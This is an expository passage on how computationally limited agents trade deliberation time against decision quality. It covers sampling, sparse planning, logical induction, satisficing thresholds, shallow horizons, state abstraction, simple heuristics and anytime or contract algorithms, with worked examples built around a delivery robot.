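Vul and colleagues, who are psychologists, asked why people often seem to decide from one or two imagined cases. They modelled an agent that makes many choices in a row, so that time spent sampling reduces the number of choices it can make. If acting takes 1 second and a correct choice pays $1, an agent that guesses at random for 100 seconds earns $50 on average. If each sample also takes a second, an agent that draws one per choice makes only 50 choices in that time and must get all of them right to earn $50. When a mistake cost as much as a correct choice earned and acting took less than ten times as long as sampling, a single sample per choice was best, averaged over easy and hard choices. When mistakes cost nothing and acting took less than twice as long as sampling, guessing was best.

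The best number of samples rises when each sample takes less time or there are more options. Vul and colleagues tested cases with up to 32 options, and the best number reached 75. In 25 earlier experiments on people, they also found that participants behaved as if they drew more samples when more money was at stake. The correlation was 0.61, although the experiments differed in many other ways.

Very small samples are risky when a rare outcome matters a lot. Suppose a route by lift takes 200 seconds, but on one trip in a hundred the lift sticks and the trip takes 8,000. The average is 278 seconds, worse than the corridor's 252. If the robot simulates only three trips, it has a 97 per cent chance of missing the breakdown and taking the lift. In *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, Lieder proposes simulating each outcome in proportion to its probability multiplied by how far its utility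 lies from the average of past experience. If the robot's past trips averaged 252 seconds, about 60 per cent of its simulations would include the breakdown. The robot then gives those simulations less weight to correct for drawing them too often, but with few samples some bias remains.

Samples may also depend on where the calculation began. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of sampling methods, starts from an initial guess and changes it a little at a time. The starting point's influence is guaranteed to disappear only as the number of changes approaches infinity. Lieder uses such a process to explain why people's estimates stay close to a number they have just heard. If each change takes time, it can be best to stop while the estimate is still biased towards its starting point.

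### Planning with a simulator

Sampling takes more computation when the value of an action depends on later decisions. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, studied problems in which an agent repeatedly takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state at random. Their planner has a simulator rather than a table of the probabilities. Given a state and an action, the simulator returns a reward and a randomly drawn next state. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor γ, which is less than 1.

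To choose among k actions, the planner works as follows:

1. It simulates each action C times from the current state, which gives kC next states.
2. It does the same from each of those states, and so on to a depth of H steps.
3. It gives the states at the bottom a value of 0 and works back up. An action's value is its reward plus γ times the average value of its C sampled next states, and a state's value is that of its best action.
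4. It takes the action with the highest value, observes the real next state and starts again.

The bottom level of this tree has (kC)^H states. With two actions and five samples of each, that is 10,000 states at a depth of 4 and 100 million at a depth of 8. This number does not depend on how many states the world has. A building with 50 doors has about 10^15 combinations of open and closed doors, but the planner can estimate an average over them from a small sample, just as a pollster needs no more respondents in a large country than in a small one.

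Kearns and colleagues prove that, for large enough C and H, the planner comes within any chosen distance of the best possible value, but the proof requires enormous trees. In a problem with two actions, rewards of at most 1 per step and a γ of 0.9, the total reward cannot exceed 10. By their formulas, guaranteeing a result within 1 of the optimum requires a depth of 79, about 55 billion samples per action and a tree with roughly 10^872 states at the bottom. A designer would have to use much smaller values of C and H and give up the guarantee.

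Even a cleverer planner would face exponential growth in some problems. Kearns and colleagues show this with a branching tree in which each step goes left or right and one randomly chosen end point holds the only reward. A tree 30 steps deep has about a billion end points. The simulator does not indicate which one holds the reward, so any planner that reliably does well must search a large share of them.

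### Beliefs about unproved statements

Sampling possible worlds does not help with Savage's remote digit of π, because the digit is the same in every possible world. An agent that has to bet on the digit without having computed it still needs a probability for each possible value. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to all the sentences of a logical language and revises those probabilities over time.

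"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 30 per cent means that the algorithm will buy or sell the share for 30 cents. An algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits from it over time while risking only a limited amount. The traders are all the strategies that a program can run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days of trading.

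Suppose, for example, that the algorithm kept charging 30 cents for "this digit is 7" across an endless series of remote digits, and a tenth of them turned out to be 7. A trader could sell a share in each, pay out an average of 10 cents and keep gaining an average of 20 cents a share for ever. A logical inductor must therefore bring its price close to 10 cents, unless some fast method predicts the digits better. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that a logical inductor learns to predict the results of long computations from those of shorter ones, well before the long ones finish.

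The guarantee excludes only unlimited profits. A trader may still make a million dollars from the algorithm's early mistakes, and the prices could be badly wrong for the first billion days. The criterion also does not limit how long the algorithm takes to compute one day's prices. A robot with ten seconds to decide therefore cannot tell from the theorem whether its current probability is any good. Logical induction precisely defines good reasoning about mathematics with limited computation, but it leaves out how soon that reasoning becomes good enough to act on.

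### When approximation is intractable

The main objection to approximation as a general remedy is that it can be as hard as exact computation. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved this in 1993 for probabilistic networks like the medical ones Horvitz discussed. Even roughly estimating a probability, given some evidence, is NP-hard in the worst case.

A small example shows why. A network contains 40 switches, each on or off with equal probability, and a fair coin. An alarm sounds if the coin lands heads and the switches satisfy some complicated logical formula, or if the coin lands tails and every switch is on. An agent hears the alarm and wants the probability that the coin landed heads. If no setting of the switches satisfies the formula, the probability is 0. If s settings satisfy it, the probability is s/(s + 1), which is at least one half. A program that always came within 0.2 of the right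 answer would therefore determine whether a formula can be satisfied, a problem that is NP-hard once the number of switches can grow.

Sampling fails here because the evidence is so rare. If only one setting satisfies the formula, the alarm sounds in about one in a trillion random simulations of the network, and the program must discard all the others. The main assumption behind *One and Done?* is that the agent can already draw samples from beliefs that take the evidence into account. Vul and colleagues calculate how many samples to draw, but even one may be hard to obtain. They acknowledge a similar objection from Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij, who argued in 2011 that even adequate approximations take too much computation for such problems, so a theory of the mind as a probabilistic reasoner has to specify its algorithm.

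These are worst-case results, so a given network may still be easy. A designer therefore has to find out which features make a problem easy and check that the agent's environment has them.

Sampling from a probabilistic network takes fewer runs when the evidence is common. If the alarm sounds in one run out of 20, a program needs about 15,000 runs to collect 738 usable samples. Even the exact calculation is fast if at most one path links any two variables and each variable depends on only a few others.

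In planning, predictable actions save the most work. If each action has only one possible result, the planner can simulate it once instead of five times, and the tree with two actions and a depth of 8 shrinks from 100 million end states to 256. Kearns and colleagues also point out that a planner can merge duplicate states. If the agent can reach only 500 different states, no level of the tree needs more than 500 entries. Shorter horizons also reduce the work, but they change the problem. A planner can also search only a limited family of strategies, such as those that use little memory, though the best strategy may lie outside it.

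### Recognising a bad approximation

A search algorithm can use values from its own search to calculate how far its answer could be from the best one. When weighted A* stopped in the junction example, the lowest unweighted f on its open list was 240 seconds, so no route could be quicker than that. The robot's 270-second route is therefore at most 12.5 per cent longer than the best, although the guarantee before the search allowed 50 per cent. The true figure was 8 per cent. In an example from Holte and colleagues, the weight is 10 and the search returns a path of length 22 when the shortest is 20. They compute a related bound from the weighted values during the search, which shows that the path is at most about 1.2 times the optimal length.

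An estimated probability comes with no such lower bound, so a designer has to look for signs that the estimate is unreliable. One test is to run the sampler from very different starting points. If one run gives a 30 per cent chance that a door is open and another gives 80, at least one has not run for long enough. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both runs may have missed the same rare possibility. The designer can also count the samples that match what the robot has observed. An estimate based on only four matches is unreliable, even if the sampler ran a million simulations.

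The designer can also compare the method with an exact calculation on small problems, such as a building with ten doors. Good results there do not guarantee good results with 50 doors, because evidence that is common in a small network may be very rare in a large one. Once the robot is working, the designer can also check its records. If doors that it rated 80 per cent likely to be open were open only half the time, either its sampling or its model of the building is wrong. An exact calculation on a small part of the building can show which. If it also gives 80 per cent, the model is wrong and more samples will not help.

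## Simplifying the problem before solving it

An agent can replace a problem with an easier one instead of approximating the answer to the original. It can accept an option that is good enough, look fewer steps ahead, treat different situations as the same or ignore most of the evidence. If a robot leaves the lifts off its map, it may find the shortest route on that map and still arrive late. More computing time would not help, because the error comes from the simplified map.

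### Calculating an aspiration level

Simon's satisficer accepts the first option that reaches its aspiration level. An agent can sometimes calculate the best level to use. Suppose it inspects options one at a time and pays a cost c for each. The value X of each option comes from the same known distribution and is independent of the others. If the best option so far is worth z, one more inspection helps only if it turns up something better, so its expected gain is E[max(X − z, 0)]. The agent should stop when this gain no longer exceeds the cost. The threshold is therefore the value of z that satisfies

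c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

The agent needs to consider only one inspection at a time. If the next one is not worth doing, later ones won't be either, because the best option so far can only improve.

For offers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of beating z is 1 − z and the average improvement is (1 − z)/2, so the expected gain is (1 − z)²/2. If each inspection costs 0.02, then (1 − z)² = 0.04 and z = 0.8. One offer in five is above 0.8, so the agent inspects five on average. Higher and lower thresholds both do worse:

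| Threshold | Average number inspected | Average value accepted | Search cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.40 | 0.575 |

The delivery robot that accepts any route under 280 seconds searches optimally if route times are spread evenly between 240 and 340 seconds and each route takes 8 seconds to evaluate. It evaluates 2.5 routes on average, which takes 20 seconds, and then drives for an average of 260 seconds. If a faster processor cut the evaluation time to 2 seconds, the best threshold would fall to 260 seconds.

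Satisficing is therefore optimal search when the agent knows the distribution and the time needed to examine each option, and neither changes during the search. Otherwise the threshold may be only a guess. If a broken lift pushed every route above 290 seconds, the robot would reject them all and never leave. An agent that does not know the distribution learns about it from each option, so a run of poor options may be a reason to relax the threshold.

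The threshold should also fall as a deadline approaches if the agent cannot go back to offers it has rejected. In the example with offers between 0 and 1, an agent that can see three more offers should accept anything above 0.66. The threshold drops to 0.60 with two more offers to come and 0.48 with one.

### Planning fewer steps ahead

Simon also described a simulated organism that survived with very simple perception and choice. As Schut and Wooldridge recount, he noted that an organism's environment and its access to information limit how far ahead it plans. Planning fewer steps ahead saves a computer a great deal of work. With ten possible actions at each step, halving a 12-step plan cuts the number of sequences to compare from a trillion to a million. The usual drawback is that the planner ignores later consequences.

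Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that an agent that has learned its model from limited data can make better decisions by planning over a shorter horizon. Suppose a robot is choosing between two routes. The first leg of route A is 20 seconds quicker than the first leg of route B, and the remaining legs take equally long. The robot has made few trips, so its estimate of the difference between the remaining legs has a standard error of 40 seconds. If it compares only the first legs, it always correctly chooses A. If it compares whole routes and its errors are normally distributed, it chooses B 31 per cent of the time and loses an average of 6 seconds a trip.

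Comparing only the first legs does worse if the later legs differ enough. If B's remaining legs are 30 seconds quicker than A's, B is the better route by 10 seconds. The robot that looks only at first legs then loses 10 seconds on every trip, while the robot that compares whole routes chooses wrongly 40 per cent of the time and so loses 4 seconds on average.

Jiang and colleagues distinguish the discount factor used to score the agent, γ_eval, from the one the agent uses to plan, γ. A discount factor of γ gives a horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, so 0.99 means about 100 steps and 0.5 means about 2. In their explanation, a smaller γ helps by avoiding overfitting, which happens when a flexible model fits chance features of a small sample and then predicts new cases badly.

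In planning, the number of policies that could be optimal corresponds to a model's flexibility. A policy specifies an action for every state. If the rewards are known and the discount factor γ is 0, only one policy can be optimal, barring ties, because the agent simply takes the highest immediate reward. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal, depending on how actions lead from state to state. With 2 actions and 10 states, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies are candidates when γ is close enough to 1. With more candidates, errors in the model are more likely to make a poor policy look best.

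For an agent that has seen n outcomes of every action in every state, Jiang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

R (γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) √(ln(2SAN / δ) / 2n)

Here R is the highest possible reward per step, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and N is the number of candidate policies. The first term is the loss from ignoring later rewards, which shrinks as γ rises. The second term is the loss from the inaccurate model, which grows with γ but shrinks with more data. The bound explains the trade-off but is too loose to use for choosing a horizon. If R is 1, γ_eval is 0.99 and γ is 0.9, the first term alone is 90, while the most an agent could lose is 100.

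To measure the effect, they generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions, and gave the planner between 5 and 50 short records of random behaviour. They set γ_eval to 0.99, which corresponds to a horizon of 100 steps. The best planning factor rose with the amount of data, but even with the most data it averaged less than about 0.65, a horizon of about three steps. They also tested planning with an accurate simulator, where the error came from sampling. An intermediate planning depth always did best, and the best depth grew with the number of simulations.

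A designer can choose γ by cross-validation. Jiang and colleagues split the data into three parts, built a model from two of them and planned in it with each candidate γ. They then scored each plan, using γ_eval, in a model built from the third part, and repeated the process with each part held out in turn. At every amount of data, this did nearly as well as the best fixed γ for that amount, and no single γ was best for all amounts. With very little data, the test can be biased towards short-sighted plans, because a model built from a few records makes the world look more predictable than it is.

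In some problems, planning over a short horizon loses little even when the model is accurate. Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, identified features that limit the loss. One is that the agent's choice of action has little effect on the probabilities of the next state. In the parcel depot, the choice of bin does not affect which parcel arrives next, so a program that considers only the current parcel's score chooses the right bin.

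### Using random play to look further

A planner can also search a few steps thoroughly and estimate the rest cheaply. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, studied an algorithm that tries every sequence of k actions and follows each with m runs of random actions to the end of the task. It averages the total reward for each sequence, takes the first action of the best one and repeats the process at the next step. If there are A actions, they define the effective horizon as

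H = k + log_A(m)

using the k and m that make H smallest while still giving at least an even chance of finding the best policy. For a task of T steps, the algorithm then needs T²A^H steps of experience.

Random play is useful for comparing positions when the better ones remain better even if the agent acts badly afterwards. A robot that drives at random from a junction near its destination will usually arrive sooner than one that starts far away, so random driving helps a robot compare junctions. But if the quickest route runs along the edge of a loading dock, random driving will often send the robot over the edge. The robot would have to search further ahead to discover that careful driving makes the route safe.

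Laidlaw and colleagues examined 155 deterministic tasks, mostly short versions of video games and grid puzzles. In 104 of them, an agent could always find the best action by trying each available action, acting at random afterwards, and comparing the average results over enough runs. PPO, a common learning algorithm, found an optimal policy in 80 of those 104 tasks but in only 15 of the other 51. Among the tasks PPO solved, a sample-size estimate based on the effective horizon, H, ranked difficulty much better than the worst-case formula did, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.24 respectively.

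In the first 50 steps of the Atari game *Freeway*, H is at most 10.2. With three actions, the formula using H gives about 180 million steps of experience, compared with about 10^25 from the worst-case formula. PPO and another algorithm, DQN, each needed fewer than 1.5 million. H can be small even when rewards are delayed, because random play can reach them. But if a single exact sequence of actions earns the only reward, H is close to the length of the whole task.

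A designer cannot easily use H to set a horizon in advance, because calculating H requires a complete table of the task's states. The theory also leaves out chance events and an agent's ability to apply what it learns in one state to similar states.

### Treating different states as the same

State abstraction groups situations together so that an agent has fewer to plan for. If only ten of the building's 50 doors are on routes the robot could use, the robot can ignore the rest and plan for 1,024 combinations instead of about 10^15.

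Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman analysed five conditions for grouping states in 2006, as *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) notes. The table lists them from strictest to loosest:

| What states in a group must share | Is the best plan for the grouped problem always optimal in the original? |
|---|---|
| The reward for each action and its chances of leading to each group | Yes |
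| The value of each action under every policy | Yes |
| The value of each action if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes |
| The best action only | No |

Grouping states that share a best action can still mislead an agent, because the agent must also choose which state to head for. Suppose a robot can take either of two corridors, each ending at a door, and the best action at either door is to go through it. The left door is 30 seconds away, with 60 seconds of travel beyond it. The right door is 10 seconds away, with 200 seconds beyond it. If the robot groups the doors and assigns both the average remaining time of 130 seconds, it heads for the right door because that door is closer. The trip then takes 210 seconds instead of 90.

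Exact conditions for grouping states seldom hold where no two situations are quite alike, so Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, studied groups of nearly equivalent states. If the optimal values of each action differ by at most ε within a group, planning with the groups loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With a γ of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, to guarantee a loss of at most 1 out of a possible 10 under this bound, an agent could group only states whose optimal action values differ by 0.005 or less.

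Finding a good grouping can take more computation than it saves. An agent cannot check most of the conditions in the table without knowing the values of actions, and it usually has to plan to find those values. Jong and Stone argue that discovering such structure is harder than learning what to do, and propose finding abstractions in easy tasks and transferring them to hard ones. The robot could learn in a small building that wall colour never matters, and then ignore it in a large one. In *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Abel (2022) argues that a good abstraction should preserve near-optimal behaviour, be efficient to build and reduce the time needed for planning or learning.

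Grouping states can also shorten the planning horizon an agent needs. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) generated 10,000 random problems with ten states each and combined the states into eight, six, four or two groups, or just one. With fewer groups, the agent generally had to look less far ahead to find the best policy for the grouped problem. With a single group, it had to consider only the next reward, because every action led back to the same group.

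They also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, with ten agents for each combination of horizon and sensor noise. With perfect sensors, the longest horizon scored highest. With moderate noise, some shorter horizons did better, and with heavy noise the agents failed to learn the task at any horizon. The result suggests that a designer who adds noisier sensors or a coarser map should choose the horizon again, although one simple task cannot show how much shorter it should be.

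### Deciding from one good clue

Some decision rules ignore most of the evidence about the options. Take-the-best compares two options one cue at a time, starting with the cue that has the highest validity. A cue's validity is the proportion of correct choices among the past comparisons in which it favoured one option. The rule chooses according to the first cue that separates the options and ignores the remaining cues. Tallying counts how many cues favour each option and gives every cue equal weight.

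Suppose a robot has to guess which of two lifts will arrive first. Its best cue is distance, since the nearer lift arrives first 80 per cent of the time. Lift A is nearer, but lift B has fewer stops to make and is already moving towards the robot. Take-the-best chooses A, while tallying chooses B because two of the three cues favour it. Linear regression would weight each cue using past cases, allowing for overlap between cues, and add up the weighted evidence.

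In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared simple rules with regression on 20 real datasets, with subjects ranging from house prices to the sleep of mammals. The simple rules sometimes predicted new cases better, which can happen because regression can overfit the cases used to set its weights. With ten cues and ten sufficiently different comparisons, regression can find weights that reproduce every result exactly, even if the results came from coin tosses. In that case, the weights would predict new comparisons no better than chance.

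Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, reanalysed the house-price data, which has ten cues for each of 22 houses. They fitted take-the-best and regression to 20 pairs of houses and tested them on the remaining 211, repeating this with 1,000 random splits. Take-the-best predicted better, but regression did better when both were fitted to 100 pairs.

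Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton drew a stronger conclusion from results of this kind in 2009. They argued that minds would gain nothing from complex strategies even if using them cost nothing. Parpart and colleagues reply that regression loses because it trusts a small sample too much, and that the remedy is to give the data less weight, not to ignore it. Ridge regression does this by choosing the weights w that minimise

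‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖²

The first part measures how badly the weighted cues X fit the past results y. The second part penalises large weights, and θ sets the strength of the penalty. Parpart and colleagues used a version in which the agent already knows which way each cue points. If θ is 0, this is ordinary regression with the direction of each cue fixed. As θ grows without limit, all the weights shrink towards zero, but their relative sizes become equal. Since only the comparison between the options matters, the method then makes the same choices as tallying. Parpart and colleagues also built a model that turns into take-the-best when the penalty on overlap between cues becomes extreme.

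On all 20 datasets, an intermediate penalty predicted new cases better than either extreme. When the models were given the direction of each cue, ordinary regression also beat tallying. The simple rules had an advantage only when the methods had to learn the directions from the data, where regression can estimate the wrong sign from a small sample.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that ignoring evidence is best even when using it takes no time or effort, but they are less useful as guidance for a limited agent. Parpart and colleagues plotted accuracy on the test cases for a range of penalties, but an agent would have to choose one penalty before seeing those cases. They also left the computation required out of the comparison. If a robot takes a second to measure each cue, and take-the-best needs two cues on average where the full model needs ten, the full model takes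 8 seconds longer per decision. If a wrong choice wastes a minute, the full model would have to be right about 13 percentage points more often to make up for the delay.

### Signs that a simplification left out something important

A designer can check a threshold by comparing it with the agent's average net result. In the table of offers, a threshold of 0.5 gives a net value of 0.71, which is above the threshold, so the agent is accepting too readily. A threshold of 0.9 gives 0.75, which is below the threshold, so the agent is too demanding. The net value equals the threshold only at the best threshold, 0.8. This test works even if the designer doesn't know the distribution of offers, provided that it stays the same.

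A designer can test an abstraction by splitting the agent's records by a feature the abstraction ignores. Suppose a robot ignores the time of day and estimates that the corridor door is open on 55 per cent of trips. At that rate the corridor takes 342 seconds on average, so the robot always uses the 300-second lobby route. In its records, however, the door is open on 80 per cent of morning trips and 30 per cent of evening trips, so the corridor would take an average of 252 seconds in the morning. If half the trips are in the morning, ignoring the time of day adds an average of 24 seconds to each trip. If the door were open on 80 per cent of morning trips and 70 per cent of evening trips, the corridor would be quicker on average at both times, and the robot could ignore the time of day without losing time.

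A planning horizon may be too short if looking one or two steps further often changes the agent's next action. The change may come from an important consequence just beyond the horizon or from an error in the model. A decision rule may be too simple if its accuracy stays flat as data accumulates while a fuller model's keeps rising, or if its mistakes cluster in cases where the cues it ignores all point against its choice.

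While it charges, the robot can also solve some of the day's problems again without the simplification. The designer should then test both kinds of plan on real trips, because the fuller plan may look better in a faulty model but take longer in the building.

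## Deciding when to stop deliberating

Sampling and search usually give better answers the longer they run, so an agent that uses them needs a rule for when to stop and act. The simplest case is an anytime algorithm, which has an answer ready whenever the agent interrupts it and tends to improve that answer with time. For example, a delivery robot's planner can start with any order of stops and keep swapping parts of the route when that makes it shorter. The robot can set off with the current route at any moment.

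Dean and Boddy (1988) argued that agents with deadlines need algorithms that give the best answer they can compute in the time available. Researchers already had methods that come within a fixed factor of the optimum in polynomial time, but polynomial time can still be too long.

### Finding the stopping time

A performance profile describes how the quality of an algorithm's answer depends on its running time. A designer can use one to set a stopping time as follows:

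1. Run the algorithm on a sample of typical problems and record the quality of its answer at regular intervals.
2. Average the recorded qualities for each running time.
3. Put a price on delay, in the same units as quality.
4. Subtract the price from the quality and choose the running time with the largest result.

If the profile is a smooth curve that flattens out, the best time to stop is when quality is rising only as fast as delay reduces the answer's value. Suppose quality after t seconds is 1 − e^(−t/2) and each second of delay reduces the value by 0.05. Quality then rises at a rate of 0.5e^(−t/2) per second, which equals 0.05 when e^(−t/2) = 0.1, so the agent should stop at t = 2 ln 10, or about 4.6 seconds. The answer has a quality of 0.9, and subtracting 0.23 for the delay leaves a net value of 0.67. Stopping after 3 seconds gives 0.63 and after 6 seconds gives 0.65, so small errors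 in timing matter little.

Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, give a more general formula that keeps the whole spread of results. If Pr(q | t) is the probability of reaching quality q after t seconds, and U(q, t) is the utility of acting on that answer at that time, the best allotment is the t that maximises

Σ Pr(q | t) U(q, t)

The spread matters when utility is not proportional to quality. For example, if a route is useless below some level of safety, its average safety is not enough to set the stopping time.

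A profile can mislead the agent if the designer measured it on easier problems than the agent faces. The table shows what happens if the agent always stops after 4.6 seconds.

| Actual problems | Quality at 4.6 s | Net value | Best stopping time | Best net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 0.90 | 0.67 | 4.6 s | 0.67 |
| Quality rises half as fast | 0.68 | 0.45 | 6.4 s | 0.48 |
| Same curve, but it starts 4 s later | 0.26 | 0.03 | 8.6 s | 0.47 |
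| Quality rises a twentieth as fast | 0.11 | −0.12 | 0 s | 0 |

An agent with the wrong profile loses only 0.02 on problems that are twice as slow, but it loses far more when the curve has a different shape. For example, a planner that checks a map for errors before searching might finish the check almost at once in a small building but need 4 seconds in a large one. If it used the small building's profile in the large building, it would stop just as the search began to produce results. On the slowest problems, the agent should not have deliberated at all.

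### Uncertain deadlines

A steady cost per second suits a robot whose parcel loses value gradually. Other agents face a deadline at an unknown time. If someone will ask for the answer at that moment and delay costs nothing before then, an anytime algorithm can simply run until the request comes. The harder case is an opportunity that may vanish without warning. If the risk is 5 per cent a second, the expected value of acting at time t is

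e^(−0.05t) × (1 − e^(−t/2))

where the first factor is the probability that the opportunity is still open. The best time to act is then 4.8 seconds, for an expected value of 0.72. At a risk of 20 per cent a second, the agent should act after 2.5 seconds, for 0.43.

The risk also affects which algorithm to use. Suppose an exact method returns a perfect answer after 5 seconds and nothing before. Its expected value is 0.78 at the lower risk, which beats the anytime algorithm's, but only 0.37 at the higher risk.

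Horvitz studied such situations in the late 1980s, in work including *Reasoning Under Varying and Uncertain Resource Constraints* (1988). He called his model flexible computation, and Hansen and Zilberstein regard it as essentially identical to Dean and Boddy's anytime algorithms. Horvitz used probabilities to describe how an algorithm might progress. Under his stopping rule, the agent continues as long as the expected net value of further computation is positive.

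### Algorithms that need to know their time in advance

A contract algorithm also trades time for quality, but the agent must set the running time before starting it. If the agent interrupts it early, the result may be meaningless. The sparse-sampling planner of Kearns and colleagues is a contract algorithm if the designer sets its search depth to fit the time available. Interrupting it early doesn't work because it has no values for the actions until it has worked back up the tree.

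An agent can make a contract algorithm interruptible by running it for contracts that double in length, the sequence that Russell and Subramanian's universal program uses for unknown deadlines. The agent keeps the answer from the longest contract that has finished. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) credits this method to Russell and Zilberstein, who proposed it in 1991. Contracts of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds finish after 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds. The worst moment for an interruption is just before a contract finishes. Just before 15 seconds, the best answer comes from the 4-second contract, so the agent has used nearly four times as long as that answer needed. At 15 seconds it has the answer from the 8-second contract, and has used less than twice the time needed.

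As in the universal program, doubling keeps the factor below 4 once the first contract has finished. Other growth rates do worse. Suppose each contract is r times as long as the one before, so that their lengths are 1, r, r² and so on. Just before contract n + 1 finishes, the time used is almost

1 + r + r² + … + r^(n+1) = (r^(n+2) − 1) / (r − 1)

The longest finished contract has length r^n, so the ratio approaches r² / (r − 1). This limit is 4.5 if r is 1.5 or 3, and reaches its minimum of 4 at r = 2. No other kind of schedule has a lower ratio, and *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) notes that, under very mild assumptions, only doubling schedules achieve 4.

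The factor applies to time, and its effect on quality depends on the profile. With the profile 1 − e^(−t/2), an agent interrupted just before 15 seconds has an answer of quality 0.86, whereas a single 15-second contract would have given more than 0.99. If it is interrupted just before 3 seconds, the quality is 0.39, compared with 0.78 from a single 3-second contract.

A prediction of the interruption time can reduce the factor to 2 without raising the worst case above 4. If the agent expects an interruption at 10 seconds, it can run contracts that double in length, ending with 1.25, 2.5 and 5 seconds, so that the last finishes at 10 seconds. But if the interruption comes at 9.9 seconds, the longest finished contract is 2.5 seconds and the factor is almost 4. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that every schedule with both guarantees is this fragile. A designer who accepts a factor slightly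 above 2 can leave a margin. If the last contract takes 4.5 seconds and finishes at 9 seconds, the factor is at most about 2.2 for any interruption between 9 and 10 seconds.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also consider an agent that has a probability for each possible interruption time. With at least one doubling schedule, the expected interruption time is then at most about 2.77 times the expected length of the longest finished contract. *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* shows how to choose the best sequence of contracts with or without such probabilities.

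### Dividing time between several deadlines

An agent with more than one decision to make has to divide its computing time among them. Boddy (1991) points out in *Solving Time-Dependent Problems* that the timing of events affects both when the agent can do a computation and when the result is useful. Boddy and Dean (1994), in *Deliberation scheduling for problem solving in time-constrained environments*, give a procedure for dividing computing time when the agent has an anytime algorithm for each decision and knows every deadline.

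Suppose a robot has 6 seconds to choose a lift and 10 seconds to choose a charging bay for later. It has one processor and a planner for each decision, with these profiles:

| Decision | Gain at first | Gain after that | Gain from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, due in 6 s | 10 points a second for 2 s | 6 points a second for 2 s | 1 point a second |
| Charging bay, due in 10 s | 8 points a second for 4 s | 4 points a second for 3 s | 2 points a second |

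The procedure works backwards from the last deadline:

1. Between 6 and 10 seconds, it is too late to think about the lift, so the bay planner gets all 4 seconds.
2. Before 6 seconds, either planner could use the time, so each stretch goes to the one that would gain more per second. The bay planner already has 4 seconds and would gain only 4 points from another. The lift planner therefore gets 2 seconds at 10 points each, and 2 more at 6.
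3. Another second would now gain the lift planner only 1 point, so the bay planner gets the remaining 2 seconds.
4. The robot runs the planners in order of deadline, with the lift planner from 0 to 4 seconds and the bay planner from 4 to 10.

The robot earns 32 points for the lift decision and 40 for the bay decision, 72 in total. It would earn 66 if it worked on the lift until that decision's deadline and then turned to the bay. It would also earn 66 if it allocated time from the present onward, always running the planner with the higher immediate gain. This would put 4 of the first 6 seconds into the bay decision, although the robot had plenty of time for that later.

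Boddy and Dean proved that the schedule is optimal if the value of each decision is independent of the others and every profile has diminishing returns. The second condition matters because the schedule would never give any time to a planner that produces nothing for 3 seconds and then a great deal. Schut and Wooldridge also describe a version for events with uncertain times. Each event has an earliest and a latest time, with probabilities for the times in between. The agent allots its processor one window at a time so that it doesn't keep thinking about an event that has already happened.

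### Checking progress along the way

An agent that monitors its algorithm's progress, rather than fixing the computation time in advance, can stop early if the answer is already good or continue if a better one seems close.

Under the simplest monitoring rule, an agent compares acting now with computing for exactly one more step. Hansen and Zilberstein call this rule myopic and prove that it is optimal if the comparison takes negligible time and if, once another step is not worth the delay, no later step is either. The second condition holds whenever returns diminish and the loss from each further step of delay never shrinks.

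Suppose a planner has a route of quality 0.4 and can run for at most 2 more seconds, each of which lowers the route's value by 0.05. In any second it has a 40 per cent chance of finding a passage that raises the quality to 0.5. After that, another second has an 80 per cent chance of raising the quality to 0.9. Under the myopic rule, the planner stops at once, because the next second adds 0.04 on average and takes away 0.05. The rule leaves out the much larger gain that may follow. Horvitz and John Breese found this problem in an algorithm for probabilistic networks, where the expected improvement was flat at first and substantial later.

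Hansen and Zilberstein avoid it with dynamic programming, which solves the last decision first and works back. For every quality q and time t, they compute

V(q, t) = the larger of U(q, t) and Σ Pr(q′ | q, Δt) V(q′, t + Δt)

U(q, t) is the utility of stopping now, and the sum is the expected value of running for another interval Δt and then choosing again. In the example, a planner with 1 second left should stop if its route still has quality 0.4. If it has found the passage, continuing is worth 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.77, more than the 0.5 from stopping. With 2 seconds left, continuing is therefore worth 0.4 × 0.77 + 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.498, more than the 0.4 from stopping.

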